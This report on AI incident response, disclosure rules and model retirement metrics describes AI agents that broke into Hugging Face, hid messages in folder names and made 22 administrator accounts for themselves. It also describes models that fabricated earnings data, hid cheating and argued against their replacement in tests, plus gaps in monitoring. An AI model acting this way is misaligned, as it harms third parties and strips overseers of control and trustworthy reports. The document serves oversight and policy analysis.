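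The change of default matters more than the number. After the 27 June alert, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new procedure, it should stop unless somebody shows that the alert was false. The responders in June could not have shown that, since the activity was real. They might still have argued that the activity was harmless, because "false positive" in the rule could mean either that nothing happened or that what happened did not matter.

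Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must immediately pause the training run if they cannot rule the alert a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is slightly firmer than OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI says it "expects" a pause and has a "goal" of notifying people in time, but it guarantees neither.

The goals also depend on several things that the 30 minutes don't measure:

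- Both periods start with a flag, so an agent that the monitors miss never starts the clock. OpenAI is still extending the monitoring, with the aim of covering every workload in which a model has tools. Fortune also notes research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to make it less likely that models would learn to hide their intentions there.
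- A decision to pause is only as good as the means of pausing, and the July shutdown took OpenAI more than a week to finish. It is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task.
- People may not answer a page. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time, which would remove the wait for a human decision in the cases where nobody is there to make one.

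The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes a newer kind of monitoring that samples a model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text that the model processes. It also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI has made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. Few companies would accept the extra cost without a recent reason to, such as a breach. A lender that rents a chatbot could not buy this kind of monitoring, because only the supplier can see inside the model.

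### OpenAI's targets for public disclosure

A company can stop an incident quickly without telling outsiders about it. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It released six reports with the framework.

According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

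| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number; generally for complex cases involving third parties |

OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give another company time to fix a flaw. If reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can take the matter to senior leadership.

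The six-business-day target could run from when an employee flags a case or from when reviewers place it on a track. Only the first would limit the whole process, because the second leaves the review itself without a time limit. Fried and Sabin write that incidents "ready for disclosure" become public within six business days, which fits the second reading better. Under that reading, a case that spent a month in review could take nearly six weeks to reach the public and still meet the target.

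The disclosure targets do not count the time before an incident is noticed. The first six reports include models that left instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating, and a model that searched public code for other people's access keys, then fabricated earnings data when it could not find the real figures. The earliest incident was in October 2025, about eleven months before the disclosure. OpenAI says it observed all six in the six months before the disclosure, which would mean since the middle of March. If both dates are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the October case.

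Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists, so the company was acting voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* had already objected to an earlier version of this claim, in which OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The article noted that OpenAI had signed the EU code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025 and sets deadlines.

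The code's deadlines are for confidential reports to authorities after serious harm or a serious breach. They don't cover a model that invents earnings data but harms nobody, or what a company should tell the public. The wiki incident shows why this limit is awkward. According to The Next Web, OpenAI distinguished it from the Hugging Face intrusion because it looked to the company like a research finding, while the intrusion had security consequences for somebody else. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known of the wiki incident for weeks. When a company classifies an event as research, no reporting deadline applies, however long the delay.

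### Why California and the EU differed over Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion was the most serious event of its kind that OpenAI had disclosed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but that OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU.

The wording of SB 53 suggests how the officials reached their view. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's loss of credentials and some private code falls far below that threshold.

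The fourth category, a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, is a closer fit. OpenAI's agents certainly got round its controls, but whether they deceived anyone is debatable. Exploiting a flaw in a server is more like breaking in than lying, although agents also passed one another messages hidden in folder names, which looks more like concealment. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably doesn't help OpenAI much, since ExploitGym was designed to measure skill at exploiting software. The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe, on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. One could argue that a model that breaks into other companies on its own initiative meets this condition, but an official could reasonably disagree.

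The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event far better. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a breach, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI had signed the code, so notifying the EU was at least prudent.

The AI Act itself may not have required the notification. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Act also defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duty on frontier developers concerns models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues against reading the definition so literally, because reporting is meant to inform the handling of systemic risk and narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and a reading confined to systems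 could defeat that purpose. LawAI adds that EU courts consider a provision's context and objectives as well as its wording, and that the code of practice supports the wider reading. This seems the better argument for models already on the market, but it is weaker for a prototype, where the obstacle is an explicit exemption rather than the definition.

### Should companies have to report more?

In the brief that GovAI, a research organisation, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara treats the Hugging Face case as evidence that the thresholds are wrong. The public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and companies that agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting by then, but it had not revealed these incidents.

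Kara makes seven recommendations. The first two would apply reporting deadlines to more events, by making near misses reportable and by including incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Two more deal with evidence. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and it should become easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it. For sufficiently serious cases, Kara wants an independent investigation, which the EU's rules do not require even when a company reports on time. The brief also proposes a trial of safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. Only the last recommendation goes beyond reporting to cover repair. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, somebody would check that they had done it, and the lessons would be shared with other companies.

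Merken and Scarcella mention a similar bill in Congress, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

The main objection to reporting near misses is their volume. In the AI Incident Database's early sample, counting them alongside actual harm would have added a little over a third to the total, but that sample came from public reports, and near misses rarely make the news. A developer that runs many thousands of tests might see agents try to get past access restrictions every day. In one of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, a model inserted instructions to ignore its developers in 27 separate summaries. A regulator could receive that as one report or as 27, and somebody would have to read them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say that how incident information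 is sorted is among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

A broad definition of "incident" is also hard to turn into law. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their working definition, partly because safety science does, but caution that the definition may not be usable as it stands. "Could have caused harm" suits a researcher who wants to catch most of the interesting events, but a company lawyer with 72 hours to decide whether it applies will either report almost everything or find a reason to report very little.

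Early reports can also be wrong. On 17 July OpenAI was writing to Hugging Face as a worried customer, and a report filed that day would have named no culprit or the wrong one. The EU rules already address much of this problem by accepting an incomplete first report. Making early reports public is a bigger danger than getting them wrong. When OpenAI found the first flaw that its agents had used, it told the software's maker privately, on 6 July. If it had been required to disclose the flaw publicly at once, other attackers might have learned the method before a fix existed. That risk is a good reason to send early reports to an authority in confidence, but it doesn't justify withholding them.

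For half a century, American pilots and controllers have reported near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, which encourages candour. The scheme works partly because thousands of similar flights take place every day, so patterns emerge from many small reports. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and their systems change every few months, so patterns may be harder to find, though a single report may also be more valuable.

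A wider reporting duty might not have prevented the July intrusion. If California had counted the 27 June alert as a reportable near miss, the 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before the agents got out again. If the period had started at the first sighting in late May, even the 15-day limit would have required a report by about 10 June. An official who received an early report would still have had to see more in it than OpenAI's own responders, who let the test continue.

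## How is a model retired, and how is compliance measured?

To decommission an AI model, an organisation has to deal with every application, account and copy connected to it. The lender in the earlier examples missed the retirement date for one of its four old scoring models because nobody remembered that a branch application still used it. Retiring that model properly would have taken ten steps.

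| Step | What the lender does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A yearly review on 1 March finds that the model makes too many errors | The review |
| Decision and date | The head of lending orders its retirement by 30 June | A signed decision |
| Notice | The model's owner tells every team that uses it | A list of teams and their replies |
| Moving dependants | Each team switches its application to the new model and tests it | Test results for each application |
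| Closing access | Engineers shut the address to which applications send cases | A test request that fails |
| Revoking credentials | Engineers cancel the model's keys and accounts | An empty list of live keys |
| Copies and descendants | Engineers look for backups, test copies and models built from this one | A list saying what happened to each |
| Archiving or deleting | The lender moves the model to locked storage or destroys it | A storage or deletion record |
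| Keeping records | The lender files the model's documentation and past decisions | An index of the files |
| Final check | Engineers watch for further requests for 30 days | A traffic log |

### Setting a date

A model may be due for retirement because it has reached an agreed age, a better one has replaced it, it has failed a review or caused an incident, or a court or regulator has ordered its withdrawal. NIST's list of triggers, copied on myctrl.tools, adds risks that the organisation can't fix itself or can't fix in time. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) adds the loss of a supplier or of the ability to maintain the system. Frimpong wants a signed authorisation for every withdrawal, to prevent "silent abandonment", in which a system falls out of use without anyone formally retiring it.

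If the lender rents a model, the provider chooses when to retire it, and that may be soon. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports a median of about 16 months from release to retirement across 22 retirements by three providers.

Some published retirement dates are only the earliest date a model could be retired, so a model still active after that date isn't overdue. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of retirement dates, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a date of "not sooner than" 15 October 2026 and was still active in early December. Anthropic announced on 9 June 2026 that it would retire Claude Mythos Preview, but six months later the date was still "to be announced". An on-time rate can't include that model until Anthropic sets a date.

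### Getting users to move

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but a preview model may get only two weeks. Both companies email customers who are using the model. An email may not reach the person who maintains the application, so OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. Some users have no direct contact with the developer. Before Anthropic retired two models in June 2026, the automation service Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using those models would fail.

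*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82% of the code changes replacing a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model came after the model's official shutdown date. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for these changes and compared their dates with the shutdown dates. Two people read a sample of 300 changes to correct for false matches.

Fewer applications broke than this figure suggests. Of the late replacements in the sample, 40% repaired a failing product, 45% mentioned no breakage, and 14% only tidied up lists of models. However, the search could not find broken applications that nobody repaired.

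Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements. About 89% of replacements came late for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% did for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Developers also had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which may have made them plan ahead and may explain some of the difference. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice for an early vision model, but 97% of its replacements still came late. Across 13 retirements, notice and lateness had a moderate negative correlation (−0.53, p = 0.06), which could be due to chance.

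In about 8% of genuine replacements, the application had hidden the failure from its users. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A supplier could therefore complete a retirement on time while its customers' products gave wrong answers for weeks.

The new model may also make different decisions. Ku and Siddiqui compared the answers of a Llama model and the replacement its host recommended on 50 approve-or-decline cases. The two disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those the old model approved and the new one declined. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a lender that changed only the model's name in its code could start rejecting applicants it would have accepted before. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

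People can also depend on a model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the Keep4o movement, cites earlier research on the closure of a companion app, Soulmate AI, in which some users described the loss as a death. A retirement notice for such users needs to include more than instructions for changing code.

### Access points, copies and descendants

A model retired in one place may still be available elsewhere. Anthropic ended Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own services on 19 February 2026, but Ku and Siddiqui note that Google Cloud had later shutdown dates for both. Microsoft has retired models region by region. OpenAI may sell customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its official shutdown. A record that a model is "retired" should therefore specify where it is no longer available.

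The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires Australian agencies to identify a system's dependencies before shutting it down. Under *Statement 41*, they must then wipe or reconfigure the servers and storage and end any cloud services. For AI agents, the standard adds each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs. Agents can also create access that nobody gave them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made for themselves, which a list of staff-issued credentials would not have included.

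A model's descendants, such as fine-tuned versions made by training it further, are harder to find than its copies. OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the base model. In 2024, however, it ended new fine-tuning on two older models and left the existing fine-tuned versions running, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Removing a source model doesn't remove the models that other people built from it. A distilled model, for example, learns from another model's outputs but runs separately, so switching off the older model has no effect on it. The connection may not appear in the distilled model's documentation. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced these connections through several generations of models and datasets, and found that the Qwen family alone had directly shaped 167 later releases. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found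 that 1,612 of 33,870 source models, about 5%, had disappeared from the repository it mapped.

The reason for retirement determines whether descendants belong in the count. If the lender retires a model because a faster one exists, the old model's descendants can keep running. But if it retires the model for unlawfully rejecting applicants, the descendants may have inherited the fault, so the lender should review or retire them too.

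### What stays behind after shutdown

A retired model can still influence decisions through the records it leaves. The lender's staff might see its scores in customers' files and treat them as facts. Frimpong's 13-step protocol therefore includes an audit of the data the system produced, a comparison of working procedures before and after the withdrawal, and a way for people to challenge past decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where tax officials used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families. By 2021, after the system had ended, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

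Frimpong also describes Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which penalised applications from women. Amazon gave up on the project, but a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018.

The protocol is a proposal, and Frimpong gives no example of an organisation that has completed it. An organisation following it must document its own failures and name someone responsible for them, which could help people who want to sue. Frimpong concedes that few would do this voluntarily and expects that regulators or large customers will have to demand it. All 13 steps would be excessive for a low-risk system. The lender's ten steps would be enough for most models, with the data audit added for those that made decisions about people.

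### The formulas

Four metrics follow from these steps. The lender's figures are invented and assume that it discovered the forgotten branch application in September.

| Metric | Formula | The lender's result |
|---|---|---|
| Decommission compliance, or on-time retirement rate | systems fully retired by their end date ÷ systems due in the period | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Remaining traffic | requests answered after the end date ÷ requests in an equally long period before the notice | 60 of 3,000, or 2% |
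| Time from trigger to withdrawal | date the last access point closed − date of the trigger | 1 March to 30 September, or 213 days |
| Ownership and date coverage | live systems with a named owner and a review or end date ÷ all live systems | 9 of 10, or 90% |

Even 2% remaining traffic means that 60 people had their applications scored by a model that had failed its review. Engineers should count answered requests, which show that the model is still working, separately from refused ones, which show that some software still needs to move off it. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by model and access key, which helps them find such software before the shutdown.

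The time from trigger to withdrawal includes the delay before anyone sets a retirement date, but the on-time rate does not. If a company takes eight months to decide to retire a model and then withdraws it within the 30-day target, its on-time rate is perfect, even though the model ran for nine months after it should have been withdrawn.

The on-time rate also depends heavily on who checks it. Suppose a larger company had 50 systems due for retirement this year.

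| What the company knows | Retired ÷ due | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have marked 47 systems as retired | 47 ÷ 50 | 94% |
| Engineers test those 47, and five still answer requests | 42 ÷ 50 | 84% |
| Auditors find ten more running systems that met the criteria for retirement but never received a date | 42 ÷ 60 | 70% |

The engineers' test lowers the numerator and takes little effort, because they only need to send each system a request. The auditors' work raises the denominator and takes longer, because they have to compare the whole AI inventory with the company's retirement criteria. If four of the remaining 42 systems had closed after their end dates, the on-time rate would be 38 of 60, or 63%. A board that saw only the first row would believe that three systems were overdue when 18 were still running.

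Ownership and date coverage would have flagged the ten missing systems earlier, because each would have appeared as a live system without a date. None of the metrics would detect a system that is not in the inventory.

### Emergency withdrawal

Long notice gives users time to switch models in a planned retirement, but it is dangerous when a model is causing harm. OpenAI therefore allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. An emergency withdrawal has no due date, so it doesn't belong in the on-time rate. A more useful metric is the number of hours from the decision to withdraw the model until the last copy stops running. This can be longer than the time to contain, because an organisation might contain the harm by blocking one feature while still looking for copies.

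Developers can shut down a model faster if its users have an alternative. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to define fallback options for customers in advance. Without them, a company might hesitate to shut down a model that an energy supplier relies on.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to know when the last copy of a model has stopped running. By 23 July 2026, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal research models, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce answers) for the main model involved and for models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version) from the same family. That checkpoint had little traffic, and OpenAI had identified it only after the 23 July report.

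OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Counting from that date, the withdrawal took three days according to the first report, or nine days if measured to the last known shutdown. On 24 July, OpenAI could have reported 100% compliance in good faith. Its technical report does not explain why OpenAI still had something to stop on 25 July if all the work had ended two days earlier. The later order may have covered more models, since it included derivatives, or the first report may have been premature.

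The checkpoint probably escaped notice partly because it had little traffic. Looking for busy systems finds most of the activity quickly, but it is a poor way to confirm that none remains. To confirm that, an organisation needs a list of every checkpoint in the family and separate confirmation that each has stopped.

OpenAI kept the models but isolated the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. It left open the possibility of returning models to use case by case under restrictions, so this emergency withdrawal was not necessarily a permanent retirement.

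### Why developers cannot recall open weights

OpenAI could search its own computers for a forgotten checkpoint, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't track down every copy this way, because anyone who downloaded them has a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person may find a copy elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Developers also can't make anyone install a safer version.

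Tracing copies helps a little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes fingerprints, which let a developer recognise models derived from its own, and watermarks in the text or images that a model generates. Both are harder to maintain once other people hold the weights, and even a perfect fingerprint would show only that a copy existed.

A developer of open-weight models should therefore report only what it controls, such as whether it closed its own service and removed the official downloads. "Withdrawn from distribution" would describe this more accurately than "retired". But a user such as the lender can retire all of its own copies if it runs the model on its own servers, and no supplier can force it to do so before it is ready.

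### Keeping or deleting the weights

After closing access, an organisation has to decide whether to delete the model or store it. Deletion removes the risk that somebody will steal the weights or put them back into service. But NIST warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase risk, because regulators or investigators may need the system later. It suggests that organisations set rules for where and how long to store retired models.

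Written records can't fully replace a working model. If a rejected applicant complains, the lender's files can show the score the model gave. Ku and Siddiqui point out that records alone can't show how the model would have responded to different facts. To find out whether the applicant would have passed with a different postcode, the lender would have to run the model again.

Anthropic has made the most explicit promise to preserve models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record its preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

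Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value particular models, and researchers lose the chance to study old ones. Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes behaved badly when it had no other way to prevent its replacement. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to resist if retirement is less final. The most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number, whereas storing their weights is cheap.

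Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls these excellent first steps but also wants developers to preserve some form of access. *Model weight preservation*, an essay from a newsletter on digital minds, welcomes the precedent but doubts that storing weights does much directly for a model's welfare. Storage as an unused file may be no better for a model than deletion, if it matters to the model at all.

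The strongest case for deletion concerns dangerous models. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines Anthropic discovering that a model has dangerous abilities in biological weapons, cybersecurity or self-improvement. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out, and Häggström argues that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve them. This seems right if the danger is severe enough. Anthropic's commitment contains no such exception, and it would be better to write one in advance than to debate it during an emergency. Most models are much less dangerous, and storing their weights securely makes it possible to investigate and study them later.

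Preservation also affects how an organisation counts retirements. Anthropic defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, and lists 5 January 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 3. Yet according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in its app, and developers can request access. Anthropic kept the model available deliberately and announced it, unlike a forgotten checkpoint, but a traffic test would show both still responding to requests. An organisation that allows such exceptions needs a separate category for them, with an owner and a review date for each.

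## Who must retire AI systems, and do they?

Few organisations have to retire an AI system by a fixed date, and fewer have to prove that they did. These duties come from legislation, government policy, a regulator's order, a bank supervisor's guidance or a developer's own schedule. The best public evidence concerns US federal agencies, which had until 3 April 2026 to fix or switch off some of their riskiest AI.

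### The federal deadline of April 2026

Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacks them.

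Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden administration's version of the policy had already required agencies to comply by 1 December 2024, so the new memorandum gave them another 16 months.

An agency can also keep a high-impact system running without all the safeguards. Its chief AI officer may waive a safeguard in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them. An agency may also decide that a use is not high-impact, but an official must explain the decision in writing if the use falls in a category that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact.

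### How many systems did agencies retire?

Federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of these as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had retired roughly 9% of the listed uses, or about 325.

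The 9% figure probably understates the retirement rate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one in the previous year's inventory that the agency has since stopped using or developing, so the natural denominator is the previous year's inventory. Brookings reports growth of 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024 and a retirement rate of 15%. GovExec gives a 2024 total of 1,757, which would make the rate 18%.

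None of these percentages measures compliance. The inventory has no field for the date of a retirement or the reason for it, so an abandoned prototype looks the same as a working system that an agency shut down because it lacked safeguards. An agency also has to list a retired use only once and can then drop the entry, so anyone who wants a longer history must keep the old files.

Shortly before the deadline, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. Missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, but some agencies admitted that they lacked required safeguards. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

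After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its inventory until July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with the one from January. Together, the two articles describe seven outcomes.

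| What the agency did | Example | Did the AI stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on the safeguards | Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses | It didn't have to |
| Retired the system | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired a tool that scored how likely people were to abscond | Yes, according to the inventory |
| Moved it back to a pilot | ICE did this with a licence plate reader in use since September 2025 | Not necessarily |
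| Changed its risk label | The Department of Energy decided that two Copilot office tools were not high-impact | Apparently not |
| Waived a safeguard | The Department of Energy waived independent review of a document search tool | No |
| Deleted the entry | The Transportation Security Administration removed an assistant for answering travellers' questions | Unknown |
| Left the work unfinished | The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards | No |

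The deadline probably led to some retirements. Veterans Affairs took four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to development. Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, retired four systems between January and July, three of them high-impact. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, which had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five since February 2019. The department did not explain any of the retirements. The inventory gives no retirement dates, so the systems could have stopped in time for the deadline or run for another three months.

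Some agencies' statements don't match their inventories. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired. NASA said it had removed the uses that did not meet requirements, but the one high-impact use it kept had no completed independent review, and its monitoring rules were unfinished. These discrepancies may be clerical errors, but they make it impossible to calculate an on-time rate from the public record.

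### Waivers and changed labels

Agencies have rarely used waivers, which they must justify every year. In April, FedScoop described the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. That waiver covered the document search tool in the table, which the department did not consider high-impact.

Agencies changed labels far more often. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label.

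Some of the downgrades look reasonable. A general office assistant such as Copilot is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Homeland Security said it downgraded a visa database because officers use it only as an advanced search tool. But Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had published about the safeguards, so nobody outside the agency can check the decision.

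Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI system is a principal basis for a decision, because people usually combine its output with their own judgement. It would be easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That test would also cover many harmless tools, but the vagueness of the "principal basis" test lets an agency that wants to keep a system decide for itself whether the duty applies.

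An agency can also leave a system off the list. In April the Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general later found that its inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had already criticised the agency in May for not consistently following the reporting rules. The system might have been exempt from the safeguards anyway because it was a pilot, but only if the chief AI officer had certified it and recorded it centrally.

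### Withdrawal under the EU AI Act

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. Withdrawal means stopping further supply. A recall reaches systems that customers already have, and aims to get them returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the lender in the earlier examples had sold its faulty scoring model to ten other lenders, withdrawal would prevent further sales but leave those ten with the faulty model.

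A requirement to act "immediately" is hard to turn into a metric, but an authority's order sets a specific deadline. If a national market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the rules, Article 79 lets it order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system by a date the authority chooses. That date can be no more than 15 working days away, and other EU product law may make it sooner. An on-time rate can then be measured as the share of ordered withdrawals that companies completed by the deadline.

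Nobody can calculate that rate for high-risk systems yet, because their requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though a recall can't reach copies the public has already downloaded.

### FTC orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has in several settlements made companies destroy models built on data they should not have had, rather than just stop using them. In earlier privacy cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but neither had to give up the algorithms it had built with the data, according to JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal.

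Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The words "in part" appear to also cover any later model that the company built from an affected one.

The FTC issued its order against Everalbum on 7 May 2021 and gave the company 90 days, until 5 August, to delete the models. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records within ten days and interview willing employees. The order lasts for 20 years.

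MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's one-year compliance report after the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for it. The company, now called Paravision, signed the report on 5 May 2022. In the only sentence about the deletion, it confirms that it had deleted what the order required and sent its sworn statements on time. Those statements are not attached, but dozens of forms on which staff acknowledged receiving the order are. The report therefore shows that managers knew about the order, but not how many models the company deleted, which ones they were or how it found them.

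Two later cases followed the same pattern:

- **WW and Kurbo.** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected children's data through its Kurbo weight-loss programme without proper parental consent. FTC records show that a court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes its terms, which again allowed 90 days for deleting models and required a sworn statement. JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms the order would affect, or whether any existed. If WW had built none, it could have complied fully without deleting anything.
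- **Rite Aid.** The pharmacy chain used face recognition in its shops. The FTC required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its photos and videos and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties. A court entered the order on 26 February 2024, as a later FTC filing notes, so these periods ended on 11 April and 26 April.

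No public proof of deletion appears to exist for WW or Rite Aid, not even a summary like Paravision's. A sworn statement is some evidence of deletion, since an executive who lies in one risks prosecution. But an honest executive can overlook a copy, as OpenAI did with a checkpoint in July 2026. Sending the model a test request works well for checking an ordinary retirement, but it is little help here because a company could keep an offline copy.

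Better evidence would start with a list of every model trained on the data, with each copy's storage location and deletion record. An independent examiner could compare that list with the company's training logs. The FTC could then publish the number of models and the examiner's conclusion without revealing trade secrets.

### Banks

American bank supervisors' guidance of 17 April 2026 dropped their 2011 advice to keep information on retired models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they rescinded that day, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners.

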